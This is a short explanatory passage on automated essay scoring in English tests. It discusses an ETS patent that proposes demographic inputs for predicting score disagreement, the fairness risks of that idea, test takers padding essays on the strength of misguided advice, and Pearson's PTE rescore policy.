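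In the ETS patent, Zhang and colleagues list the writer's ethnicity, gender and native language among the possible inputs to the model that predicts disagreement between human and machine scores. Using them could protect groups that the machine marks inaccurately if a flag only sends the essay to a human reader, but it would penalise people for their background if a flag lowers the mark.

Test takers' intent also varies. Hughes and Clesham avoid the word "cheating" because many test takers have simply followed bad advice about what earns a high machine score. For example, some pad their answers with irrelevant material because they believe they must fill all the available time.

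A wrong zero can greatly lower a test taker's Writing score and is hard to challenge. According to Pearson's *PTE Academic Scoring Information for Teachers and Partners*, the essay accounts for about 31 percent of that score. A test taker can ask for one rescore, in which two humans mark every extended answer in the test and a third settles any disagreement. The new result replaces the old one even if it is lower, and Pearson doesn't explain why a score changed.
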